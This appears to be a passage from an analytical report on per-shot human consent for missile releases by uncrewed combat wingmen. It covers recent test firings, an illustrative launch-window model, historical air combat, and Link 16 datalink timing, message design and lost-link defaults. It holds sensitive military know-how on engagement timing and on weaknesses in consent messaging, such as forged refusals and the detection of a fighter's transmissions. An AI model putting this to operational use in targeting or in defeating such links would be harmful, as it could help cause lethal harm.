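| Kizilelma, Turkey, November 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The drone's own radar | A jet-powered target drone |
| MQ-28, Australia, December 2025 | Someone aboard the E-7A | In the E-7A surveillance aircraft | An F/A-18F fighter | A jet-powered target drone |
| YFQ-44A, United States, July 2026 | An unnamed operator | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A simulated aircraft |
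| YFQ-42A, United States, November 2026 | A human, according to Air Force policy | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A simulated aircraft |

Turkey's Kizilelma, an uncrewed jet built by Baykar, fired first, off Sinop on the Black Sea coast. Baykar's *BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA STRIKES WITH SUPERSONIC MISSILE* and Janes date the shot to November 29, 2025, though The Aviationist (2025) gives November 28. According to Janes, the drone detected the target with its own radar, then launched a Turkish-made Gökdoğan missile. TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* reports that a camera on the target recorded the missile arriving almost head-on.

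The human role is much less clear. Baykar described the drone as "independently employing" the missile against a target outside the operator's line of sight, according to Turkish Minute (2025). The drone therefore had an operator, but this description does not establish whether that person approved the release, chose the target or only supervised. Australian Defence Magazine noted that it was not known whether the drone had acted wholly autonomously. Five Turkish F-16s took part, one as a safety chase aircraft and two with the heads of Baykar and the radar's maker on board. Their presence is not evidence that an F-16 pilot approved the shot, although it made the test look like crewed-uncrewed teamwork.

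In an earlier test, Kizilelma tracked a real F-16 from about 30 miles and passed live target data to an inert missile that it carried but did not release, Turkish Minute reports. Engineers then modelled where the missile would have gone. Such a test can check tracking and the firing solution against a crewed fighter without endangering its pilot.

The Australian test on December 8, 2025, is the most informative about per-shot consent. Three aircraft took off from separate places: a Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter, and an E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner with a large radar and a cabin of operators. In Boeing's account, an E-7A operator took custody of the MQ-28 in flight. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the MQ-28, then identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 moved into position, received authorisation from the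 E-7A and destroyed the target with an AIM-120. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) says the target was a Phoenix, an Australian-made jet drone.

The authority to fire and the best view of the target were therefore in different aircraft. The person who authorised the shot relied, at least partly, on an identification by the Super Hornet's crew. That person also had a much easier job than a fighter pilot would, because E-7A operators work at consoles while other people fly the aircraft, usually well back from the fighting. The test supports the idea that a remote human can authorise a single missile, but it provides little evidence that a pilot could do so while manoeuvring against an enemy.

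Boeing does not say whether the operator who had custody of the MQ-28 in the Australian sequence also authorised the shot. Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* reports that Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the head of the Australian air force, described the target being handed off through the E-7A, which then passed the MQ-28 the authority to fire. The article adds that Boeing and the government have not released the full control scheme, the datalinks used or the sensor chain in the final moments before launch. It is therefore impossible to know how long the MQ-28 held its approval, or whether it checked the target again before firing.

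The first American shot, in July 2026, was at a "digital target", meaning a simulated aircraft. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) gives the order of events as described by Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president. The YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, Anduril's software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and it fired "as instructed". With one missile and one target, the test would have looked the same whether the operator approved that particular shot or only selected the target and let the software choose when to fire.

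Shushnar did not say where the operator was or where the track came from. He called the test a "beyond-line-of-sight strike", which could refer to the distance to the simulated target or to the operator. The operator was presumably not in an F-22, since an F-22 pilot first directed a YFQ-44A in flight three months later.

General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target" but declined to give more detail for security reasons (*In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026). The missile's radar could not have detected an aircraft that existed only as data. He probably meant that the missile steered toward the simulated position, which would test the guidance updates but not the radar's final search for the target. An Air Force spokesperson told Air Force Times that the AIM-120 was inert (*Air Force completes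 first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). Since the missile flew normally, this means it had a working motor but no explosive warhead.

The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November 2026 over the China Lake range in California, also at a digital target (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). The YFQ-44A had used a rail under its wing, so this was the first American test in which a wingman had to open a weapons bay before release. General Atomics' president called it a "complex weapons shot", but he was praising the bay and its benefits for stealth (Felstead, 2026, *GA-ASI and USAF launch AMRAAM from YFQ-42 weapon bay*). Neither Felstead nor Rogoway (2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*) identifies who gave the command to fire. The best public evidence that a human did is a general assurance from the U.S.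 Air Force that humans will have authority over release decisions throughout development and testing (*Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*).

Simulated targets are a sensible way to begin because engineers can test a missile release without putting another aircraft in the missile's path. They also remove most of the uncertainty that makes it hard to approve a shot. The testers know what and where the target is, and no friendly aircraft will get in the way unless they add one to the simulation. The Turkish and Australian tests used real aircraft as targets, but the organisers had launched them and knew they were only standing in for enemy aircraft. None of the public accounts describes a wingman cancelling an approved shot because the situation had changed.

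## How much time a long-range engagement leaves

A pilot usually has tens of seconds to approve a long-range shot. In a simple head-on encounter, about 40 seconds might pass between the first useful moment to fire and the last acceptable one. If the enemy appears late, or the shooter has to turn away early, that can shrink to five or ten seconds. The two-way radio delay and the pilot's thinking must both fit within that time.

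The speeds and distances in the worked example are illustrative, not data about any real weapon, but a simple model is still a fair place to start. *Analytical Modeling of Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* recommends such models for quick screening, as long as their assumptions don't undermine the purpose of the analysis.

### The distances that matter

*Weapon Engagement Zone Maximum Launch Range Estimation Using a Deep Neural Network* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2021) defines the maximum launch range as the greatest distance from which a missile will hit a target that does not manoeuvre. A target that turns will probably escape a missile fired from that far away. Within the shorter no-escape range, the target is very unlikely to get away even with a hard defensive turn. A missile also has a minimum range, about 2 km for the one simulated in the paper, because it needs some distance to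 arm itself.

Air forces set these limits differently. According to Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2025) in *PoKER*, some use an outer limit at which the missile has spent all its energy by the time it reaches the target. They add that a pilot inside the "no-escape" zone may still survive by using countermeasures. Their main criticism is that the limits describe extreme cases and so give a pilot little help in choosing the best moment to fire between them.

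After firing, pilots also watch distances to the target that they call "poles". FlyAndWire (2020), a flight-simulation site, quotes the definitions from an Air Force tactics manual. The A-pole is the distance between the shooter and the target when the missile's own radar takes over. The F-pole is the distance between them when the missile hits. The E-pole is the closest a pilot can get to an enemy before turning away and still outrun any missile that enemy could have fired.

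### A 40-second window

The length of a launch window depends on how far apart the aircraft are when it opens and closes, and on how fast they approach each other:

launch window = (opening range − closing range) ÷ closing speed

Suppose a wingman and an enemy fighter fly straight at each other, each at 300 metres per second (m/s), or about 670 miles an hour. Their closing speed is 600 m/s. If the wingman can first usefully fire at 60 km and must fire by 36 km, it has 40 seconds to fire, because the two aircraft take that long to close the 24 km between those ranges.

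The window opens when the target comes within the missile's reach only if everything else needed for the shot is already in place. If nobody identifies the target until it is 48 km away, the window opens at that distance and lasts 20 seconds.

The range at which the window closes is mostly a judgment about risk. The missile would still work much closer in, and if a 2 km minimum range were the only limit, the window would last 97 seconds. But the shooter gets easier to hit with every second. Using uncrewed aircraft could make consent easier here, because a commander who is willing to lose wingmen could let them continue to 24 km, which would give the pilot another 20 seconds to decide.

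A cautious commander would have much less time. Suppose the E-pole is 36 km, so the wingman must turn away by that range, and that it has to guide its missile until the missile is 15 km from the target and its own radar takes over. If the missile averages 900 m/s, the wingman has to launch by 57 km to finish guiding it in time, which leaves a window of five seconds.

The wingman could recover some of that time by turning partly aside after firing, as pilots commonly do, while keeping the target just within its radar's view. If it turned 60 degrees off course immediately after launch, it would approach the enemy more slowly and the window for consent would grow to nearly 20 seconds. Another aircraft could also take over guiding the missile, which would free the wingman to turn away at once, so the time available for consent depends partly on which aircraft guides the missile after launch.

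### What a late approval costs

When approval comes late, the hit is delayed by less than the approval was, because the aircraft keep closing while the wingman waits. A missile fired from 60 km at 900 m/s, toward a target approaching at 300 m/s, hits after 50 seconds. If the approval comes ten seconds late, the range has shrunk to 54 km and the missile needs only 45 seconds. It hits 55 seconds after the wingman could first have fired, five seconds later than with prompt approval.

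In general, each second of delay postpones the hit by

(missile speed − shooter speed) ÷ (missile speed + target speed)

which is 600 ÷ 1,200, or half a second. A shot delayed by *d* seconds therefore arrives about *d*/2 seconds later. The bigger cost is that the shooter ends up closer to the enemy.

| Delay | Range at launch | Hit, counted from the opening of the window | Distance to target when the missile's radar takes over | Distance to target at impact |
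|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 km | 50 seconds | 37.5 km | 30 km |
| 10 seconds | 54 km | 55 seconds | 34.5 km | 27 km |
| 20 seconds | 48 km | 60 seconds | 31.5 km | 24 km |
| 40 seconds | 36 km | 70 seconds | 25.5 km | 18 km |

If the enemy has the same missile and fires the moment the window opens, a wingman that keeps flying straight ahead is hit 50 seconds later. With a ten-second delay in firing, the wingman's own missile is already homing by itself by then and will probably hit the enemy too. If the delay is longer than 25 seconds, the wingman is destroyed while its missile still needs guidance, and the shot may be wasted unless another aircraft can take over the guidance.

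A delay also has a benefit, because a missile fired from closer in is harder to escape. Assume that the illustrative missile is dangerous for 50 seconds, which is what gives it a reach of 60 km against an oncoming target. If the target turns and runs at the moment of launch, the missile gains on it at only 600 m/s and can catch it from no farther than 30 km. If the target takes 15 seconds to react, that distance grows to 39 km, and with a 30-second reaction it is 48 km. (These figures ignore the time that the turn itself takes.)

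The reaction times come from *PoKER*, in which Dantas and colleagues simulated 10 million launches against targets that began to turn 15 to 30 seconds after the shot. They based those times on fighter pilots' judgment rather than combat data. An enemy with a good warning receiver might react sooner.

The first shots in the 40-second window are the least likely to hit, because at 60 km almost any turn defeats the missile. A pilot who spends 20 seconds on the wingman's request loses a poor shot and gets a better one, if the wingman survives to take it. But an early shot can be worth taking even if it misses, because the enemy may have to turn away and give up the initiative. Higby (2005) accepts this argument in *Promise and Reality*, a paper otherwise very sceptical of long-range missiles.

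The approval request should show the pilot the estimated probability of a kill, both now and if the shot is delayed. *PoKER* uses machine learning to estimate this probability from the positions and speeds of both aircraft and a guess at how the target will react. Its best version was off by an average of 2.3 percentage points when tested against the simulator that had produced its training data, but it may be less accurate for a real missile. With estimates of, for illustration, 20% now and 60% in fifteen seconds, a pilot could judge whether there was any reason to hurry.

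### When the target turns, runs or appears late

The model assumes that both aircraft fly straight and level at the same height and at constant speed, and that the missile has the same average speed at every range. The missile assumption matters least. It makes delay look slightly worse than it is, because a real missile slows down as it coasts. A missile fired later, at shorter range, therefore has a higher average speed and makes up more of the lost time than the model predicts.

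A target can end the opportunity for a shot by turning away. At 300 m/s, a fighter in a level 5 g turn, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times their weight, needs about 20 seconds to reverse course. If it starts the turn 48 km away, it is within the illustrative missile's range before the turn but out of range afterwards, so an approval given before the turn would be out of date.

The *d*/2 rule fails in a tail chase, where the wingman follows a fleeing target. If both aircraft fly at 300 m/s, the range stays constant, so a shot delayed by ten seconds arrives ten seconds later. If the target is faster, the shot arrives more than ten seconds later, and the target may soon be out of range. But a fleeing enemy is usually not about to shoot, so there may be less need to fire.

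The missile loses speed sooner in the thicker air at low altitude. If that halved both the opening and closing ranges in the example, the window would run from 30 km to 18 km and last 20 seconds. Dantas and colleagues simulated 50,000 launches in 2021 and found that a missile's maximum range varied widely with the conditions. The middle half of the maximum ranges fell between about 10 km and 31 km, and the longest was 76 km. The shooter's altitude and the angle of its nose at launch had the clearest individual effects, though neither was strong. Some of the simulated conditions were unrealistic, and the sample included fleeing targets as well as oncoming ones. Even so, an opening range of 60 km would be near the top of what that missile could do, so 40 seconds is probably a generous estimate.

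A surprise contact leaves the least time. If the wingman's sensors first pick up an enemy at 40 km, the aircraft close to the 36 km limit in less than seven seconds, and somebody still has to identify the contact. Detecting the enemy earlier or turning away is a better remedy than designing a faster approval button, which would help little in this case.

Turning works because it lowers the closing speed. If the wingman flew at a right angle to the approaching enemy, they would close at roughly 300 m/s and take 80 seconds to cover the same 24 km. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015) describes an imagined battle in which uncrewed aircraft do this so that long-range missiles from a crewed aircraft can reach the enemy before the drones need to fire. A wingman waiting for consent could do the same. If its radar or missile needed to face the target, it would have to turn back before firing,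 which would use up some of the time it gained.

### What happened in combat

For most of the missile age, pilots could not use the full range of their missiles because they could not reliably identify distant targets. Higby studied the four Cold War campaigns with documented long-range shots by American or Israeli fighters. Crews in those campaigns fired 632 radar-guided missiles and scored 73 kills. Only 61 of the missiles were fired beyond visual range, and they produced four kills. Higby attributes the shortage of long-range shots to poor means of identification, which led commanders to restrict such shots for fear of hitting friendly aircraft.

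The Gulf War of 1991 was different because surveillance aircraft could often watch Iraqi jets take off. Stillion reports that these aircraft typically identified the enemy about 130 km from the American fighters. In the engagements beyond visual range, American pilots on average picked up the enemy on their own radars at 78 km and fired at 19 km. At a closing speed of 600 m/s, going from 78 km to 19 km would take 98 seconds. This is a rough estimate because it combines two averages and some of the Iraqi aircraft were slower or flying away.

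A pilot approving a wingman's shot could have fitted a decision into those 98 seconds. Much of the wait in 1991 was useful anyway, because crews had to be sure that the aircraft was hostile. They could fire without further checks if a surveillance crew had declared it hostile. Otherwise the rules required confirmation from two independent sources. A missing transponder reply was not enough, Stillion explains, because so many coalition aircraft were flying that, if 5% had faulty equipment, an aircraft that failed to reply was about as likely to be friendly as Iraqi.

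Another engagement left the pilots very little time. On the first day of the war, Lieutenant Commander Mark Fox was flying one of four F/A-18s on their way to bomb an airfield when a surveillance crew warned of two MiG-21s about 28 km ahead. The two groups were closing at 1,200 knots (617 m/s), very near the speed in the worked example, which put them 45 seconds apart. Within 20 seconds, Fox and another pilot had each shot down a MiG. Stillion estimates that if the MiGs had been behind the F/A-18s, they would have needed almost four minutes to catch up.

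Fox made the decision in the cockpit of the aircraft that fired. If that aircraft had been an uncrewed wingman, a ten-second approval would have taken half as long as the whole engagement did. The shot might still have been possible, since 25 seconds remained before the aircraft would have passed each other.

The evidence from 1991 supports only cautious conclusions. Higby could confirm the range of only five kills beyond visual range, all between 16 and 30 km, closer than the 36 km at which the example's window closes. Most of these crews were firing the older AIM-7, which has a shorter range than modern missiles. Higby also notes that the Iraqi pilots took no evasive action when American radars locked on to them. Against an enemy with comparable missiles, waiting until 19 km could be fatal.

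Stillion and Higby also interpret the same war differently. Stillion counts 16 of the 33 engagements between fixed-wing aircraft as beyond visual range and credits 28 missiles with 22 hits, some of them on debris. Higby accepts 16 as the upper limit and could not establish how many long-range shots had missed. Higby also cites a later case from January 1999, when American fighters fired six radar-guided missiles of three types at two Iraqi MiG-25s and all missed. Higby's paper does not give the ranges, so it is unclear whether the crews fired too early or the missiles failed for other reasons.

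Stillion's database ends with two kills in September 2001, so it leaves out more recent long-range combat, including the wars in Ukraine and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. It supports the claim that identification used to take more time than the missile's reach allowed, but a designer cannot use it to estimate how much time to expect against a modern fighter.

### Software that fights at long range

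Simulated missile shots give flight times of the same order as the worked example. In *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), a simulated AIM-120 fired from 30 km took 28 or 36 seconds to hit, depending on how it steered. The worked example would give 25 seconds for that distance. The simulated missile started at a large angle to its target and had to turn first, which may explain part of the difference. Sun and Tan call the result a sanity check rather than a validation of the weapon, and the original flight paths are no longer available.

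*BVR Sim* is an open environment for training software to fight in groups of up to ten on each side. In its standard scenarios, the software makes a new decision every 0.4 seconds, or 100 decisions in a 40-second window. The aircraft in the example get only 240 metres closer between decisions. A pilot who takes ten seconds to approve a shot is by far the slowest part of the process. An enemy that lets its software fire without asking would fire ten seconds earlier, and in the example its missile would arrive five seconds sooner than one from a wingman that had to wait for approval.

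That does not prove that the side with human approval would lose. In *BVR Sim*, the trained software decides only whether to fire, and the simulator then chooses an eligible target and a weapon. No human takes part, so the published results don't measure how waiting for approval affects the outcome. A researcher could easily measure this by adding a wait of five, ten or twenty seconds before each release and counting how many more fights the delayed side lost. The result would probably depend heavily on how early each side detected the other.

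The most relevant American research is AI Reinforcements (AIR), a programme run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022) reports that the programme began in November 2022 with a call for AI that could fight beyond visual range in groups. DARPA's *AIR* describes a plan to develop the software on crewed F-16s and then move it to an uncrewed aircraft.

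Those F-16 flights started in the summer of 2026. A test pilot took off from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, handed control to the software, and took over again for the landing. DARPA (2026) described this as testing with a human on the loop, meaning a pilot in the cockpit who can flip a switch to take control of the aircraft.

Brigadier General James Valpiani, who was then running AIR, told Aerospace America that in earlier DARPA flights the software had "perfect" information and fought simulated opponents. The new flights make it use the sensors of an ordinary F-16, which leave it with the same gaps in knowledge as a human pilot. With a real radar, the software may have to wait for a better track or a firmer identification, as the crews of 1991 did, instead of firing as soon as the target is in range, as it could with perfect information. If so, part of the delay that people blame on human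 approval would remain without it.

The tests are due to begin with dogfights and move on to single opponents at growing distances, then two against two and finally four against four. Valpiani said new human pilots may need one or two years to become proficient at four-against-four combat. In August 2026 the programme was still planning its move from one aircraft to several, according to Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*. DARPA intends to pass the results to the collaborative combat aircraft programme. Until the group flights happen, there is no public evidence from real aircraft about how quickly such software can reach a sound decision to fire at long range. Valpiani said "many hard questions remain" about how well it will perform and whether people can trust it.

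### Slow phases and fast ones

Approval delays a shot the least when the pilot can give it before the window opens. The table applies the worked example to several situations, using the average detection distances from 1991 for the first two.

| Situation | Time available | Likely cost of waiting for consent |
|---|---|---|
| A surveillance aircraft identifies an enemy at 130 km | Almost two minutes before the window opens | None, if the pilot answers early and the approval is still valid at launch |
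| The wingman's radar detects an enemy at 78 km | 30 seconds before the window opens | Little, if identification is quick |
| The target is already within 60 km | Up to 40 seconds | 600 metres of separation per second |
| The first detection is at 40 km | Less than seven seconds | Probably the shot |
| An enemy missile is 15 km away and closing head-on | 12.5 seconds until it hits | None for evasion, but probably the chance to fire back |

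An early approval is more likely to be out of date by the time the wingman fires. A sensible compromise would be for the pilot to do only the slow work early, studying the track and its identification while the target is still out of range. The wingman could then send a short final request when the shot becomes useful. The pilot would still approve each release, but would already be familiar with the target.

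A second missile is harder to fit into the window. In the example, the first hits or misses after 50 seconds, when the aircraft are 30 km apart and the window has been closed for ten seconds. A pilot who wants to know the result before approving another shot must accept more danger or turn the wingman away first. Otherwise, the pilot must approve the second missile while the first is still flying, which has the same weakness as approving a salvo.

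The fastest phase begins once an enemy missile is in flight. If the missile travels at an illustrative 900 m/s and the wingman notices it only at 15 km, the wingman has 12.5 seconds if flying toward it and 25 if already flying away. A pilot should not have to approve an evasive turn in that time, and per-shot consent does not require it, because it covers only weapon releases. Researchers already assign evasion to software. The system in *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025) takes over only once it detects an approaching missile, and the training in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) penalises software for failing to defend the aircraft.

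Firing back, by contrast, needs the pilot's consent, and there may be no time to get it. But a return shot has limited value as a defence, because destroying the fighter that launched the incoming missile won't stop the missile once it is homing with its own radar. The shot could help earlier, while the missile still depends on updates from the fighter, if it made the enemy turn away and stop guiding. In the example, that period lasts 37.5 seconds, which is long enough for a pilot to answer if the wingman or another aircraft detected the launch. After that, a wingman that holds its fire mainly loses the chance to shoot down the enemy even if it is destroyed itself, and to protect the crewed fighter behind it.

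## Sending the request and the approval by datalink

Approving a shot takes at least two radio messages, a request from the wingman and a reply from the pilot. Radio waves cross 20 miles in about a tenth of a millisecond, but each aircraft may wait much longer for its turn to transmit. On Link 16, the standard tactical datalink of the United States and NATO, the two waits could total anywhere from well under a second to 24 seconds, depending on how planners divide the airtime. In the 40-second example, a 24-second wait would leave the pilot 16 seconds to decide.

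The Air Force has not published the format of a consent request or named the link that will carry it in combat. Link 16 is the best public stand-in because its timing and message list are published.

### What the messages have to contain

The table shows one workable set of fields.

| Message | Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A request number that the wingman uses only once | The reply may attach to a different request |
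| Request | The target's track number, position and velocity | The pilot and the wingman may have different aircraft in mind |
| Request | The shooter | Two wingmen may both fire |
| Request | The weapon and the number of missiles | The pilot may approve one missile and the wingman fire two |
| Request | The target's identity and the evidence for it | The pilot cannot tell a firm identification from a weak one |
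| Request | The time of the sensor data, and an expiry time | The pilot may approve a shot based on old data |
| Reply | "Approve" or "refuse" | A signal that only confirms receipt may pass for an approval |
| Reply | The request number, with the track, shooter and weapon repeated | The approval may attach to the wrong track |
| Reply | Proof of who sent it | The wingman may act on a message from someone with no authority to approve |
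| Acknowledgement | The number of the request and the answer received | The pilot does not know whether a shot is coming |

A pilot's approval can be applied to the wrong track even when all the equipment works. Suppose a wingman requests a shot at track 41 and the pilot approves. While the reply waits for its turn to transmit, the wingman loses track 41, cancels that request and sends a new one for track 44. If the reply contains only the wingman's call sign and the word "approved", the software will match it to the open request, and the wingman will fire at track 44, which the pilot has not considered. If the reply also included the number of the request it answers, the software would match it to the cancelled request for track 41, and the wingman would not fire.

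Repeating the track number would also prevent that mistake, but track numbers can change. When one target has two numbers, a unit sends a Link 16 correlation message so that everyone keeps one and drops the other. If the network drops track 41 in favour of track 58 while an approval for 41 is on its way, the wingman could transfer the approval to 58 or cancel it. Cancelling is safer, because the two tracks could be different aircraft, but it requires another request and approval. The wingman should also cancel if another unit on the network changes the target's identity before the missile leaves.

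A pilot who approves a shot and receives no acknowledgement cannot tell whether the approval or the acknowledgement was lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, after two commanders who must agree on a time to attack by sending messengers through enemy territory. If any message may fail to arrive, no number of acknowledgements can make both sides certain that they agree. An expiry time limits the damage because the pilot knows when the approval can no longer release a missile, even without knowing whether the wingman received it.

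### How long Link 16 takes

Link 16 radios share their frequencies by taking turns. According to *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014), a public guide from Northrop Grumman, which makes datalink equipment, the network divides each second into 128 time slots of 7.8125 milliseconds, and 1,536 slots make up a 12-second frame. Planners assign slots to each aircraft, which either transmits or listens in any given slot.

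One slot carries 210 to 840 bits of message data, depending on how tightly the radio packs them. A consent request might need about 250 bits (an illustrative estimate), roughly the size of 30 letters of plain text, so it could fit in one slot. Nearly all the delay comes from waiting for that slot.

If an aircraft transmits every *T* seconds, a message that becomes ready at a random moment waits *T*/2 on average and *T* at most. For the whole exchange:

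average wait = (wingman's interval + pilot's interval) ÷ 2

longest wait = wingman's interval + pilot's interval

Intervals of 3, 6 and 12 seconds are the most common in Link 16 networks, according to Northrop Grumman, but the system allows much shorter ones. A relay, meaning another aircraft that repeats the message, adds a delay of 6 to 31 slots, or at most 0.24 seconds. The computers at each end also need time to prepare, check and display the message, and the table assumes an illustrative 0.2 seconds for this in each direction. The table also assumes that both aircraft have the same number of slots.

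| Slots per 12-second frame | Interval | Average wait for both messages | Longest wait for both messages | Longest total with processing and one relay each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 seconds | 12 seconds | 24 seconds | 24.9 seconds |
| 4 | 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 6 seconds | 6.9 seconds |
| 16 | 0.75 seconds | 0.75 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 64 | 0.19 seconds | 0.19 seconds | 0.38 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

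At the example's closing speed of 600 metres per second, the aircraft get 15 km closer during the longest exchange in the top row and less than 1 km closer during the longest in the bottom row. Even four slots a frame might be too few for the cautious commander whose launch window lasted five seconds.

Giving consent messages more slots leaves fewer for other messages. A pilot and four wingmen with 64 slots each would use about a fifth of all the slots on one net, which is a group of radios sharing the same pattern of frequencies. Relaying every message would double that. Planners can run several nets at once, but an aircraft can use only one net in each slot. The 12-second case is probably too pessimistic for a system designed around consent, since planners would have good reason to give these messages more frequent turns.

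Link 16 already has messages for many of the steps before and after a shot. A mission assignment designates a target for a fighter, which must acknowledge the assignment with a "receipt/compliance" response. Other messages pair a friendly aircraft with a target or report the status of an engagement. No message in Northrop Grumman's list is described as a request for permission to fire. If the Air Force used the assignment message for approvals, its software would have to distinguish clearly between "take that target" and "fire now". The Air Force could instead create a dedicated consent message, because Link 16 leaves some message numbers for individual countries and services to define.

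Measurements are scarce. The clearest published figure concerns a satellite extension of Link 16 that the US Navy designed for its ships. A network of four units sharing 180 tracks at 2,400 baud took about 20 seconds to give every unit a turn. Northrop Grumman estimated 24 to 26 seconds for the same conditions. A request and a reply that both just missed their turns would take at least 40 seconds, the entire launch window in the example. The Navy left air control and other time-critical functions out of that system. Modern satellite links can be much faster, so the figure illustrates the delays possible on old, crowded networks and is not an estimate for a wingman.

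### Stealth-fighter links and the wingmen's radios

Stealth fighters have their own links because Link 16 is easier for an enemy to detect. The F-22 uses the Intra-Flight Data Link and the F-35 uses the Multifunction Advanced Data Link. The F-35's link is directional, concentrating its signal toward the receiving aircraft, and has a high data rate. Northrop Grumman, which developed the F-35's link, does not state the delay for either link. Directional links might avoid long waits, but the public evidence does not establish that.

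These links were also built for aircraft of the same type. Janes reported that in a test called Project Hydra, equipment on a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft connected an F-22 to five F-35s through their own links. A similar gateway could carry consent messages between a fighter and a wingman with different radios, but the exchange would fail if the gateway broke down or went out of range of either aircraft.

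Another option is to give both aircraft the same new radio. On October 21, 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet that General Atomics uses for testing. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025) says that each aircraft carried an L3Harris software-defined radio, which lets engineers change the signal format through software. The companies identified the equipment as BANSHEE datalinks and Pantera radios. L3Harris (2024) describes Pantera as a rugged unit for running advanced signal formats and BANSHEE 2 as a smaller radio for small drones. Both can run Waveform X, the company's jam-resistant format, but the F-22 flight may not have used it.

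The flight is good evidence that an F-22 pilot can send commands to an uncrewed jet over an added radio, but weak evidence about approving shots that way, because there appears to be no public figure for how long a command took or how many messages failed to arrive. The production wingmen may also carry different radios. Before the F-22 directed a YFQ-44A in October 2026, Anduril had tested fighter control in simulations that included the real hardware and software, according to D'Urso. Such tests would be a good place to measure delay under controlled conditions.

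The government's main published standard for the wingmen, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), sets common software interfaces so that the Air Force can put one company's mission software on another company's aircraft. The Air Force has flown Collins software on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI software on the YFQ-44, according to Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026). Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* describes a separate demonstration in which a Northrop Grumman aircraft performed target engagement manoeuvres using software other than Northrop's, then switched back to Northrop's own.

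A common consent message matters more when software is interchangeable. If one supplier's software treated "approve" as permission to fire one missile and another's treated it as permission to attack until the target was destroyed, switching software could change what the pilot was approving. A-GRA would be a natural place to define each field in the message, but public descriptions do not show whether it does.

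### Lost, late, duplicated and forged messages

If an approval is lost, the wingman holds its fire, but a late approval is more dangerous because it looks valid. The wingman can reject a late approval by checking its expiry time, if both aircraft agree on the time. Link 16 suits this because its radios must synchronise their clocks to take turns transmitting. Once synchronised, a radio can keep time well enough to operate for up to three hours, so a short outage should not make the time stamps unreliable.

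A wingman may receive the same approval more than once, either because the pilot got no acknowledgement and pressed "approve" again or because both the original message and a relayed copy arrived. If the software treated each copy as a new approval, the wingman might fire two missiles. The software should act on only one approval per request number but acknowledge every copy, since the pilot may have missed the earlier acknowledgement.

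Link 16 guards against forgery by encrypting both the message and the pattern of the radio signal, and by identifying the sender in each transmission. Because members of a network share keys, correct encryption is good evidence that a message came from a member, but weaker evidence that it came from the pilot who may approve this shot. A consent message could add an authentication code made with a key that only the fighter and the wingman hold. The code should cover the whole message, including the request number and expiry time, so that nobody can attach a genuine approval to another target.

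A designer could reasonably require weaker proof for a refusal than for an approval, because a false refusal loses a shot, while a false approval could destroy a friendly aircraft. But if the wingman accepted refusals too easily, an enemy could keep it from firing by forging them. Requiring full proof for both is simpler, and silence would still count as a refusal.

Even when the datalink works perfectly, replying can expose the fighter to detection, because a fighter staying silent behind its wingman has to transmit each time the pilot approves a shot. The F-35 does not transmit on Link 16 when it is trying to stay hidden, for the same reason. A directional link helps by sending less of the signal away from the wingman, but a wingman flying ahead is often roughly between the fighter and the enemy, so the beam may point toward both.

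The risk of the enemy detecting the fighter's transmissions also limits how often the wingman can check the link. If the wingman may fire only when it has heard from the pilot within the last second, the fighter would have to transmit once a second, or 600 times in a ten-minute fight. Sending that signal only between approval and weapon release would reduce the risk of detection and still protect the pilot's chance to cancel.

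### When no reply comes

If the pilot does not answer, the wingman's software must choose which default or defaults to follow without knowing whether the pilot is busy, the link has failed or the pilot's fighter has been destroyed.

| Default | What the wingman does | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Keeps the missile and turns away if necessary | The shot, and perhaps the wingman |
| Retry | Sends the same request again | Time in the launch window, and more transmissions for the enemy to detect |
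| Relay | Sends the request through another aircraft | Extra airtime, and an aircraft in the right place |
| Pass authority | Sends the request to another operator | A less informed decision, and a risk of conflicting answers |

Holding fire is the only default that works without a radio. Every other default depends on the radio and can fail, so per-shot consent requires the wingman to hold fire if time runs out before the pilot approves the shot. The 2012 directive's lost-link rule does not require this.

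Retrying works best against brief, random interference. If each message has, for example, an 80% chance of arriving, a request and its reply both get through 64% of the time. Three independent attempts would raise that to 95%. If each aircraft can transmit only every three seconds, the waits alone could take 18 seconds, compared with about one second for aircraft with 64 slots per frame. Jamming would also make the attempts less independent, because whatever blocked one message would probably block the next.

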